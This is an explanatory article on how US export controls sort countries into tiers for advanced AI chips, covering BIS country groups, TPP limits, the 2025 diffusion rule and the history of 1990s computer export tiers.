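# Country Tiers in AI Export Controls and How Allied Trust Is Assessed

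## What does it mean to sort countries into tiers for AI exports?

Country tiers in AI export controls are rankings a government uses to decide how easily buyers in each foreign country can obtain advanced AI technology, mainly the chips that train and run AI models and sometimes the models themselves. Buyers in a favored country can order the chips much as they order other equipment. Buyers in a less trusted country need the exporting government's permission first, and for a few countries the government refuses by default. The United States runs the most elaborate system, since most advanced AI chips fall under its export law wherever they are made.

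The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, runs that system. In January 2025 it published the AI diffusion rule, which put every country into one of three tiers. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The current rules have no numbered tiers, but they still sort countries into groups, which are still commonly called "tiers".

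### One shipment, several answers

Suppose a seller ships 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from Taiwan to a data center in Frankfurt in December 2026. If a German company is buying them for its own work, the destination does not trigger a US license requirement. The seller does need a license if the buyer is the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the requirement also depends on the parent company's country.

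Now suppose the German company keeps the chips but rents 800 of them over the internet to a firm in Shanghai. Until November 2026, on the usual reading of US law, nobody needed a license for that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a seller to apply for one if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social networks, because the bureau considers them a smaller security threat.

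BIS named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips may move on to an unauthorized destination, user or use. A supplier therefore needs a license to ship chips to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur. It doesn't need one to ship them to an American company at the same site, provided that it reports the transaction. But if the American company rents most of the machines to a firm in Shanghai, the supplier does need a license.

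A seller needs a license in any case to supply a data center in China. In January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced an expected refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The regulations govern exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", where an item gets a new user or use without crossing a border. Controlled items appear on the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* divides into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry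 has a code, with advanced AI chips under 3A090, in the electronics category, and the computers built around them under 4A090.

US export controls can apply to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a German company buys, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology. The version for advanced chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two parts, the first of which concerns the product. The chip must be of a listed kind, and it must either be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of that technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American design software or machinery, so almost every advanced chip meets these conditions.

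The other part concerns the destination, and BIS has widened it. In late 2024, the rule covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or bound anywhere for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The diffusion rule replaced this with "any location worldwide", in the text preserved by AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded the rest of the diffusion rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the November 2026 rule. Chips can be subject to US law without needing a license. The chips for the German company are subject to the EAR from the day they leave the factory, so a later resale or change of use can trigger a license requirement even though the original sale did not.

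Ranking countries is a foreign policy decision as well as a technical one, in the sense that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always decide alone. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November 2026 rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's official term for AI.) The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five already named after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

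### Licenses, presumptions and country groups

A license is permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless there is a strong reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither outcome. A license exception lets an exporter who meets stated conditions ship without applying. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, remained after the diffusion rule ended. It lets private firms receive chips for development, production or storage before the chips go to customers outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS's 2025 version required exporters to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and to update the records at least every six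 months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sets out country groups, which largely determine which of these treatments applies. Group A includes partners and members of international control arrangements, and Group D includes countries of concern. Five subgroups matter for AI chips.

| Group | What it collects | Examples | Usual effect for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
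| A:5 | Closest export control partners | Germany, Japan, South Korea | No license on account of the country |
| A:6 | Partners with somewhat narrower privileges | Israel, Taiwan, Singapore | As A:5, but Singapore is now a named exception |
| D:1 | National security concern | Vietnam | License |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | License |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | License, which also follows the country's companies abroad |

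Officials drew up these groups for other purposes, and some countries appear in more than one. Israel is in both A:6 and D:4, because the United States can regard a country as a friend and still worry about missile parts. The chip rules have dealt with such overlaps by disregarding a D:1 or D:4 listing for any country that is also in A:5 or A:6. D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes, and if BIS's table differs from the State Department's list, the State Department's list prevails. Cyprus was in D:5 when the law firm Gibson Dunn listed the group's members in January 2025, but it is not in D:5 in the current table. A decision about arms sales can therefore change a country's access to AI chips even if no one has examined its data centers.

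A country's group also no longer determines by itself whether exports to it need a license. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, the group of closest partners that includes Germany and Japan. But according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the same rule expressly named the country to keep a license requirement on certain chips, unless the buyer and every end user are on a list of approved entities. For an Emirati company that wants those chips, the list matters more than the country's group.

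### Counting computing power

Limits in these rules come in units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast a chip can calculate. The control list entry for advanced chips defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

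An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast and the result is the same. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them. The TPP calculation ignores this shortcut.)

That figure can be used to convert legal limits into numbers of chips. The November 2026 rule treats computing power for companies from arms-embargoed countries as significant above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The Frankfurt company's plan to rent out 800 therefore needed a license. A plan to rent out 700 would have needed one only if other machines in the same data center, or in data centers linked to it, brought the total above the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, scores about 36,000 TPP, so about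 330 of them reach the same limit.

TPP measures how fast a chip can compute. Rules on AI models have instead used the total number of operations spent on training, and the diffusion rule set its threshold at 10^26. At full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take a little over four years to reach that total. TPP also leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. Both matter a good deal in practice, so TPP is usable for legal purposes but gives engineers only a rough measure of performance.

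### Places, companies and sites

Governments can classify other things besides countries when they control AI exports. The simplest control is based on destination, such as a license requirement for chips going to Vietnam. Such a control is easy for shippers to apply but also easy to evade. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS found that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries.

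The headquarters test treats a company by the country where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany is therefore treated as Chinese and loses the easier access that its location would give it, while an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia is treated as American and avoids the restrictions that apply to Malaysia. Applying the test requires knowing who owns the buyer, which is straightforward for a large listed company and much less so for a new trading firm. The November 2026 rule therefore requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

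A third approach is to approve individual sites. Under the validated end user program, a named company applies in advance to receive controlled items at stated locations. BIS opened the program to data centers in 2024. In January 2025 it set criteria for physical security, staff, suppliers and permitted uses, along with audits and regular reports. Approving a site requires far more information than placing a country on a list, and it is a better indicator of risk. It is also slow and favors operators that can afford the paperwork.

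In practice, most rules combine the three. The treatment of Malaysia starts with a place but exempts companies based on where they are headquartered. The Emirates' new status also starts with a place, but then depends on named entities.

### Chips, weights and use

Governments can also choose what to ration. Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical, expensive and made by few factories. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control because anyone with a copy can send another across the world in moments. The diffusion rule would have required licenses for the weights of the most powerful closed models, which developers keep private, but not for published weights. The November 2026 rule removed that control.

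The third possibility is to limit use over a network, where the chips and weights stay in place. US export law has mostly not restricted this kind of use. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS similarly concluded that a foreigner who used software on an American server without being able to download it had received no export. By that reasoning, a person abroad who queries an AI model in a US data center receives nothing that needs a license.

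The new rule narrows this position. BIS still does not license the rental of computing power itself, but its chip licenses now depend on who will rent the chips. If a data center later takes on customers who affect the license, that change of use can count as a transfer that requires permission. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements contestable, so what requires a license may still change.

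### Why sort countries at all

The simplest argument for tiers is that governments have few people to check shipments. Gibson Dunn thought in 2025 that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States. Tiers let an agency leave low-risk countries alone and focus its reviewers on the others. They also shift some of the work to foreign governments, which makes sense only if those governments police their own companies.

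Sorting countries into tiers can also make chip exports more predictable, as long as the list doesn't change. A data center takes years to plan and finance, and its backers want to know before they buy land and power whether the chips will arrive. The November 2026 rule went on public display on November 16 and took effect three days later, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The old list had been of little use to developers in Thailand or Brazil for planning.

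Tiers also give governments something to bargain with. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS said the Emirates' promotion reflected the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US security interests and its commitments to protect American technology. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule may face import restrictions or a lower export control status.

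This last use of tiers fits poorly with the others. A government can be a loyal military partner but have customs officers who never inspect server shipments, and a government with excellent customs may decline to follow Washington's policy on China. If one ranking serves both as an estimate of leakage and as a reward for cooperation, an outsider cannot tell which of the two a country's rank reflects. Washington may then trust a country through which technology leaks, or restrict one that would have kept it safe.

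Whether tiers are worth having therefore depends on what evidence governments use to judge one another, how much a wrong judgment damages an alliance, and whether sorting countries delays rivals any more than controls on particular companies and sites would on their own.

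## How did earlier systems for ranking countries by trust work out?

Governments ranked one another for technology exports long before AI chips existed. During the Cold War, the Western allies did so jointly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. CoCom kept a shared list of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its satellites, and its members could block one another's sales. It ended in 1994, partly because of disagreement over which countries to control once the Soviet bloc had gone, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a background paper for the US Congress.

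Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. The members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself who may buy them. A member that refuses a sale reports the refusal to the others within 60 days, and any of them may then make the sale instead. So after 1994, each exporting government had to rank other countries itself. The United States soon did this for fast computers, and its system is the closest precedent for the AI chip tiers.

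### The four computer tiers

President Clinton announced the computer tiers in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, the measure now used for AI chips, MTOPS was calculated from the hardware's design, and a machine's speed on real work could differ considerably from its rating. A good personal computer in 1998 scored about 400 MTOPS.

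The best account of the system comes from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists the original tiers as follows.

| Tier | Countries | Who was in it | What needed a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Nothing, though sellers kept records |
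| 2 | 106 | Latin America, South Korea, most of Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Computers above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and the rest of the Middle East, Vietnam | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | 7 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Practically everything, with refusal expected |

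Although Israel was a close US partner, it was in tier 3 with China and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that this tier held countries that posed a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion, either themselves or because of their region. Between January 1996 and September 1997, Israel bought 48 of the 220 fast computers that American firms sold to tier 3 countries, second only to China, which bought 77.

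Officials placed countries in tiers by six criteria: weapons programs of concern, membership in international control regimes, the quality of the country's own export controls (including the risk of diversion), overall relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and past licensing history. The list is sensible, and most of it would work for AI chips. But it mixes evidence about whether technology would leak with evidence about whether a country is friendly, and GAO found little analysis behind the limits attached to each tier. Nobody had assessed what particular countries could do with faster computers. A former official said the Defense Department had not done so because it had not been asked to. A Stanford University study that the government relied on was supposed to address the question but lacked the data to answer it.

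The government required licenses for computers sold to military buyers in tier 3 starting at 2,000 MTOPS, even though the Stanford study concluded that computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. Officials could not tell GAO where the 2,000 figure came from.

### Leaks, notices and visits

The tiers reduced the licensing office's workload. Approved licenses for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, even as exports grew several times over, and 72 percent of the machines sold after the change went to tier 1. In tier 3, however, the seller now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. In China, where many state companies had ties to the armed forces, government and industry officials told GAO that sellers often lacked the information to tell. Sellers' records were also patchy, and one company listed the purpose of several overseas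 sales only as "resale".

In one notorious leak, seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who count 16 computers, add that the US government had refused several exports for Russian nuclear work before the laboratory got its computers by evading the rules. Russia refused to return the computers, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a nearby commercial computing center.

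In 1997, in the case more relevant to tiers, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. Hong Kong was in tier 2 and China in tier 3, although Hong Kong had just come under Chinese rule. The computer went back to the United States that November. GAO began presenting exports to Hong Kong and China together to show the potential risk, but the State Department objected that US law treats Hong Kong as a separate territory for trade.

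Congress responded with a law in November 1997, and regulations put it into effect in February 1998. Sellers now had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. Commerce also had to check every such computer in person after delivery, whether or not the sale had needed a license.

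Commerce fell behind on the visits at once. Johnson (2000) reported in *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, that by September 1999 Commerce had checked 104 computers, about 27 percent of the fiscal year 1998 exports that the law required it to check. Two-thirds of the unchecked computers involved China. China had allowed no visits before June 1998. Under the arrangement it then accepted, it treated American requests as non-binding, had one of its own ministries do the checking, let US embassy staff attend only by invitation, and ruled out any visit more than six months after a computer arrived. Commerce told a congressional commission that more than 700 checks in China were outstanding by January 2002, some for computers that had since become too slow to fall under the controls.

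Even a completed visit established only where a computer was. Energy Department officials considered it easy to hide what a machine was doing. To find out, experts would have had to examine its internal data, which would have been expensive and which the owner would probably have opposed. The officials who made the visits had no training in computers. Britain, France and Germany refused to admit American inspectors, as rivals did, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results. That practice is perhaps as useful a definition of a trusted country as any of the six criteria.

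### The limits kept rising

The government meanwhile raised the speed limits again and again, as these figures from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson show.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
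| January 2001 | Merged with tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Merged with tier 1 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In about six years the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold. Some increase was unavoidable, because by 2004 many ordinary desktop computers scored above 7,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 rules a Chinese office would have needed an American license to buy one. Officials therefore tried to set each limit just above the performance of computers that would soon be on general sale. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be common within months.

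But the forecasts came from the industry that wanted to sell the computers. In December 2001 the President justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early the next year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten companies he had named and found only one making such a server. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. The existing limit had hardly restricted trade. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

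There was also little sign that buyers would turn to other suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a second report from that September, on foreign competition, reported that American manufacturers named no tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad, and the main competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls.

The government's better argument was that buyers could get around any limit by connecting several smaller computers into a cluster. GAO agreed, and its *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" mainly for this reason. Clusters made from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the license limit for tier 3 was 28,000, and a research center in India had built its own cluster. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent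 to their cost. Much of the software was free on the internet.

Clusters had drawbacks, though. Los Alamos officials told GAO that running one was harder than building it, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also could not be split into parts for many machines to work on at once. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, while the State Department said clustering had made control impossible. GAO objected in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. A license limit on whole computers could not keep a determined government from getting serious computing power, but it probably made that power slower to get and harder to use.

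The speed measure had also become outdated. GAO found that MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. TPP leaves out much the same things. A group of experts had found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

GAO's most serious complaint, however, was that nobody had defined what the controls were for. The law required the President to consider every militarily significant use of the newly released computers. The President's August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, but a government-funded study listed 172 that ran on machines within the new limit. Defense officials later said that the 190,000 level reflected the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that level met 98 percent of the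 Defense Department's computing needs.

By January 2001 President Clinton had come to support ending the controls, but the 1997 law prevented it, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives narrowly voted against repealing the law's computer provisions. The tiers became less important anyway as the limits rose. In 2002 the United States raised its limit alone while its Wassenaar partners kept theirs at 28,000 MTOPS, and State Department officials worried that this would make future agreements harder. The partners accepted the higher figure that December. A year later, according to BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), exporters could ship computers up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to all but embargoed and sanctioned countries. The regulations on BIS's website still refer to "Tier 3 destinations" in a license exception covering computer technology and source code.

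### Moving up the list

Countries moved between the computer tiers, usually upward. Romania rose from tier 3 to tier 2 in 2000, and in 2002 the government announced Latvia's move from tier 3 straight to tier 1. India's later promotion is the most instructive.

In 1998 India was in tier 3 and had just tested nuclear weapons. The Energy Department judged that data from those tests might let India's weapons designers make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. In August 2018, BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5, the group of closest partners. The main practical benefit was fuller use of Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception created in 2011. It lets exporters send many controlled goods to A:5 countries without applying for a license if the buyer first acknowledges the conditions in writing. Countries in A:6 get a narrower version.

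India had earned part of this promotion through steps that outsiders could verify. It had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018. It had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China opposed its entry. Washington promoted it anyway, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner, which also figured in the Emirates' promotion in 2026. Membership in a regime shows that a government has accepted common lists and rules, but it is weaker evidence of how customs officers enforce them. The promotion did not carry over to AI chips, for which the diffusion rule of January 2025 put India in the middle tier.

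Lists can also move a friendly country down, as Japan did in 2019 when it removed South Korea from its list of preferred destinations.

In September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide license requirements on certain quantum computers, chipmaking machines and other advanced technologies, with an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that adopt equivalent controls. This was a more exact test than earlier ones, since countries qualify item by item. A country can have easy access to one technology and still need a license for another. Japan, Italy and the United Kingdom were among the first to benefit. The exception was partly a way around Wassenaar, which works by consensus and includes Russia.

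This exception offers the clearest bargain in any of these systems. A government knows what it has to do, others can check by reading its regulations, and a country gains nothing by being a good military partner in general. The exception also restores a little of what CoCom had, since the countries that benefit restrict the same goods, although none of them can veto another's sales. It does not test enforcement, so a country could copy the American list word for word and then inspect very little.

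The European Union has taken a simpler approach. Its general export authorization EU001 lets firms send most listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to certain destinations without individual licenses. Under the EU's 2021 regulation, these are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. The authorization excludes the most sensitive goods, and an exporter that learns of a weapons-related use loses it for that sale. Most other exports need a license from a national authority. The EU leaves South Korea and India off the list, though the United States puts both in its closest group, and South Korea gets only a separate authorization for a narrower range of goods. Both the EU and the United States are careful exporters with much the same information, so a country's rank must depend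 partly on who ranks it.

### What carries over to AI chips

The computer tiers give good reason to expect that limits based on speed won't last. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the TPP of the previous generation's H100, and sellers of last year's chips will always be able to point out that better ones exist. The January 2026 decision to review some chip sales to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, fits the pattern. If the 1990s are a guide, most of the market evidence for the next change will come from the people asking for it.

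Chips are likely to leak through places that rank above their final destination, as the Sun computer did through Hong Kong. The November 2026 rule's treatment of Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries amounts to an official admission of this problem. The record of inspection visits is less discouraging than it looks, because the host was usually the government under suspicion. Malaysia has less reason to keep inspectors out of a server hall than China had, and an ally that does its own checks may need few American visits. But confirming that the chips are where they should be will not tell officials who is using them.

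The comparison fails most clearly on clustering. In the 1990s, the parts of a cluster were free to trade. Exporters could send processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in much of tier 3, including China and Russia, and personal computers were on sale everywhere. Today's controls apply to individual AI chips, and the November 2026 rule counts the machines in a data center together with those in any data centers linked to it. Anyone building a large system from uncontrolled parts has to use much weaker chips and pay for more of them, along with the power and networking they need.

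Chip controls can tolerate small leaks that would have defeated the computer tiers, provided that someone notices when the leaks become large. Seventeen computers sold to a nuclear weapons laboratory were a serious loss because a few machines could help its designers, whereas seventeen H100s would do little for a company training a leading AI model.

In 1998, allied officials told GAO that they did not enforce US re-export rules on American computers that had needed no license, and GAO could not establish whether tier 1 countries were re-exporting them. US law now covers more than it did then, but even with the foreign direct product rule, enforcing it on a chip in Frankfurt still depends largely on German officials.

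The computer tiers offer almost no guidance on chip rental. Regulators assumed that a country had to possess a computer to benefit from it, so inspectors looked for machines that had been moved. A Chinese company can now rent chips and use them remotely while they stay where the license requires.

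## How did the 2025 AI diffusion rule sort the world?

The computer tiers of the 1990s limited how fast a single machine could be, and buyers got around them by linking slower machines together. The AI diffusion rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), limited the total computing power that a buyer, a company or a whole country could accumulate, so linking machines no longer got around the limit. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and companies had until May 15 to comply.

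### Who was in each tier

The "three tiers" are shorthand used by people outside BIS. BIS wrote a list of favored destinations, kept its existing arms-embargo list, and treated all other destinations as a single group.

| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy; in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; in North America, Canada (and the United States itself) | No limit on the number of chips |
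| 2 | Everywhere else, including Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Limits on each buyer, country and approved company |
| 3 | Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China (with Hong Kong), Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe, and Macau | Refusal expected, as before |

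BIS put a country in tier 1 if its government had taken measures against diversion and its companies seemed likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The rule contains no country-by-country assessment.

The tiers matched neither alliance membership nor BIS's own country groups. The restrictions applied to 17 of the European Union's 27 members, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), and 19 of NATO's 32 members were outside tier 1. Taiwan was in tier 1 although BIS ranked it in A:6, while Poland and India were in tier 2 although BIS ranked them in A:5. Tier 2 also put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, as Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

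Cyprus is the country most likely to confuse readers of the lists, because it is an EU member that the United States had long kept under an arms embargo. The State Department suspended the embargo for a year from October 2023. BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) then removed Cyprus from Country Group D:5 in May 2024, and it has stayed out since. Cyprus was therefore in tier 2 when the diffusion rule appeared. Gibson Dunn's list of tier 3 countries from the same month wrongly includes Cyprus and omits Nicaragua. If the suspension had ended, Cyprus would have moved from tier 2, where the supply of chips was limited, to tier 3, where refusal was expected, without any change to the diffusion rule.

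The rule also applied the headquarters test, so a buyer got tier 1 treatment only if both it and its ultimate parent were in tier 1 countries. A Polish company's data center in Frankfurt therefore did not qualify for the exception that covered German companies.

### The worldwide license requirement

Before the diffusion rule, sellers needed no license to ship advanced chips to countries such as Poland and Brazil, unless the buyer was owned by a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule required a license for every destination and then created exceptions. BIS wanted to be able to examine any sale that looked risky, and to know where the chips were and who was using them.

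The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's score, and some weaker chips with a lot of computing power for their area. Outside tier 3, sellers did not have to apply for a license for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers.

For companies in tier 1, the change was mostly paperwork. Each buyer signed a single certificate promising not to pass the chips to a company based outside tier 1 without BIS's permission. The buyer also promised not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a closed model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

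### Four buyers in Poland

A buyer in a tier 2 country such as Poland had several routes to advanced chips, depending mainly on how many it wanted. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

The first buyer is a university that wants 1,500 H100s, or 23.7 million TPP. Under a license exception called Low Processing Performance, each buyer outside tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. The university had to certify that it was still within its limit and buy directly from an exporter, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. The supplier had to notify BIS before sending any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The limit reset each January, so the university could have bought another 1,700 the following year. In AGORA's copy of the regulation, the limit applies to the "ultimate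 parent entity", so all of a company's subsidiaries shared one limit.

The second buyer is a firm that wants 20,000 H100s, or 316 million TPP. It needed an ordinary license, and BIS would have presumed approval until Poland used up its national allocation, then refused further applications. Every tier 2 country had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, which is about 49,900 H100s. This one purchase would have taken 40 percent of Poland's. Another firm could have bought the same number, which would have left fewer than 10,000 for any others.

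The firm had to attach a purchase order or contract to its application, and the license generally lasted one year, which made it hard to reserve part of the allocation for later. Small orders under the license exception did not count toward the national total, and neither did chips delivered before 2025. Chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. BIS planned to publish running totals so buyers in Warsaw could see how much of the allocation was left.

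If a government assured Washington that it would protect the chips, BIS could also raise the country's allocation to up to double the usual amount, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s). The regulation included a list for countries that had given these assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

The third buyer needed 60,000 H100s, or about 950 million TPP. That was more than Poland's entire allocation, and even if Poland had secured the full increase, this firm would have used 60 percent of the new total. Its better option was to become a "national validated end user", a company approved for one country. Each such company had its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027.

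| Period | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter | 2,690 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter | 3,482 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

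These figures are limits on the total number of chips a company could own, not on how many it could add each quarter. An approved Polish firm could have owned 60,000 H100s by mid-2025 and more than five times as many by 2027. None of them would have counted toward Poland's national allocation, and BIS could have approved several companies in the same country, each with the full limit.

To get approval, however, the company had to meet detailed security conditions, show that it did not depend on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and give BIS a list of its customers. It needed permission to use the chips to train a model above 10^26 operations in Poland, but not to run existing models for customers there. The rule is inconsistent about the Polish government's role. One passage made an agreement between the two governments a condition of approval, while another only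 allowed Washington to seek assurances.

The last of the four is a large American cloud company that wants to build a data center near Warsaw. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could apply to become "universal validated end users". One approval then covered data centers anywhere outside tier 3, provided that the company notified BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. The limits on these companies were shares of their own computing power, counted across the whole corporate group:

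- at most 25 percent outside tier 1
- at most 7 percent in any one tier 2 country
- for American companies, at least 50 percent in the United States.

If the cloud company owned the equivalent of one million H100s, it could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the national allocation. A smaller American company with 20,000 H100s could have put only 1,400 there by this route, fewer than the university could buy in a year without a license. A company at its 7 percent limit in Poland would have had to add about 13,300 chips elsewhere to add another 1,000 there.

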